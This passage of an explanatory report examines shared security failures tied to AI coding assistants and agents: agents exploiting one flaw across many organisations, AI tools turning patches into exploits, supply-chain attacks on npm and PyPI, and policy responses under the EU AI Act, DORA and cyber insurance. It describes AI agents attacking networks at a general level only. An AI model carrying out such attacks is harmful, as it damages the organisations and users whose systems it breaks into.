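All the victims ran the same program, so the break-ins show how quickly agents can exploit a shared flaw. After breaking in, the attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified, according to SC Media. Variety among the networks behind the shared program may have protected many of the others, though the attacker may not have tried equally hard everywhere.

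Unit 42 describes another campaign in which an AI agent searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from attacks a person carried out by hand. These two cases suggest that agents are still better at repeating a known attack than at adapting to what they find inside a target.

Differences in code could soon do little to delay attackers. In the earlier invented example, an attacker needed 40 hours per site to find flaws in 240 unrelated websites. If an AI agent needed only one hour per site, 240 agents could search them all in an hour.

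Defenders have the same tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing them has been much slower. According to Anthropic figures quoted in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%.

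The project had started only the month before, which gave many maintainers little time to fix flaws. But Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details.

Even a fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI system built to do this automatically. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw concerned and found it before the fix was public. Ezra and Zhang report that in October, attackers were trying to exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, 12 hours before a fix came out.

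According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the company also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, which a worm must be able to do.

A shared component with an active maintainer and automatic updates gains the most from AI finding vulnerabilities, because one search and one fix can protect every user within days. If users take 87 days to install the fix, the discovery may help attackers more than it helps them. Custom code written on an assistant's advice is in the weakest position, because agents can attack it with little effort and it has no active maintainer to fix it.

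### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Registry checks already stop some attacks, and detection can be fast. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published harmful versions of axios, an npm package with about 83 million downloads a week, and the security company Socket detected them within six minutes, according to Ong and Vikati.

Agents could make better use of such warnings if they waited before installing new releases. Waiting a few days would have kept them from installing the infected versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within hours. A rule requiring this would need an exception for urgent security fixes. In Ong and Vikati's tests, neither Claude Code nor Codex pinned its packages to specific versions. Pinning would at least have prevented unexpected changes later.

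**Staged releases** give a new model to a small group before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but to let its partners fix software before attackers had similar tools, not to test the model's everyday advice. Staging suits faults like CrowdStrike's, because a crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but a missing lockout could go unnoticed through every stage.

For hidden flaws, comparing each new model with its predecessor is more promising. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that makers do this separately for every weakness class, because an average can improve while one class gets worse. The method can work, since they found the lapses in GPT-5.6 Luna this way.

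Testing the answers that many users receive would address the risk of shared failure more directly. Burtch argues that audits should examine what happens when many people adopt a suggestion that is acceptable for each of them individually. A maker could send a common request thousands of times, in different words and from different starting projects, and count how often the same flaw, package or password recurs. If a flaw appears in 1% of answers, a test with 300 requests has a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

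Independent researchers already run small tests of this kind. Irregular, for example, exposed a serious problem with only 50 requests for a password. The EU's AI rules do not specifically require such tests. Finding a repeated answer is easier than deciding whether to change it, because a good library should be recommended often.

**Incident reporting** is partly in force. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to track serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the authorities. A break-in at one small firm would rarely qualify, and the firm might not know that an assistant wrote the code. A useful system would have to collect many minor reports and check them for the same flaw, much as the Georgia Tech researchers do with published vulnerabilities. There is no good evidence yet that reporting to the AI authorities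 has prevented a common failure.

### Insurance and regulation

Insurers also have reason to worry about common failures, because an insurer that can pay ten claims a year may not survive a thousand in one week. Some already limit this exposure. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. The insurer Chubb offers policies with separate limits for "widespread events" that affect many customers at once.

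These limits protect the insurer and leave more of the loss with its customers. They would reduce the number of failures only if insurers also charged less to firms that review AI-written code or avoid the most common defaults. To set those discounts, an insurer would need to know which assistants its customers use and how similar the resulting flaws are, and there is almost no good data on that similarity.

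The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also consider the number of users. Makers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft and tampering.

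A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names four risks that makers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category covers a model that helps attackers, but not one that gives a million customers the same weak login page. A maker could treat repeated bad advice as a further systemic risk under the code, but could also follow the code closely without measuring that risk.

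EU financial rules deal with dependence on suppliers more directly. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess whether they rely too heavily on one, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important service. Regulators can also name suppliers as critical to the whole sector and inspect them. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

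The supplier registers show regulators how many banks depend on the same company. That should help them prepare for an outage at a model's maker, especially if many banks reach its model through one cloud company. But the registers do not list the code that banks' programmers wrote with an assistant's help, so a flaw that several banks had copied from the same advice would not appear in them.
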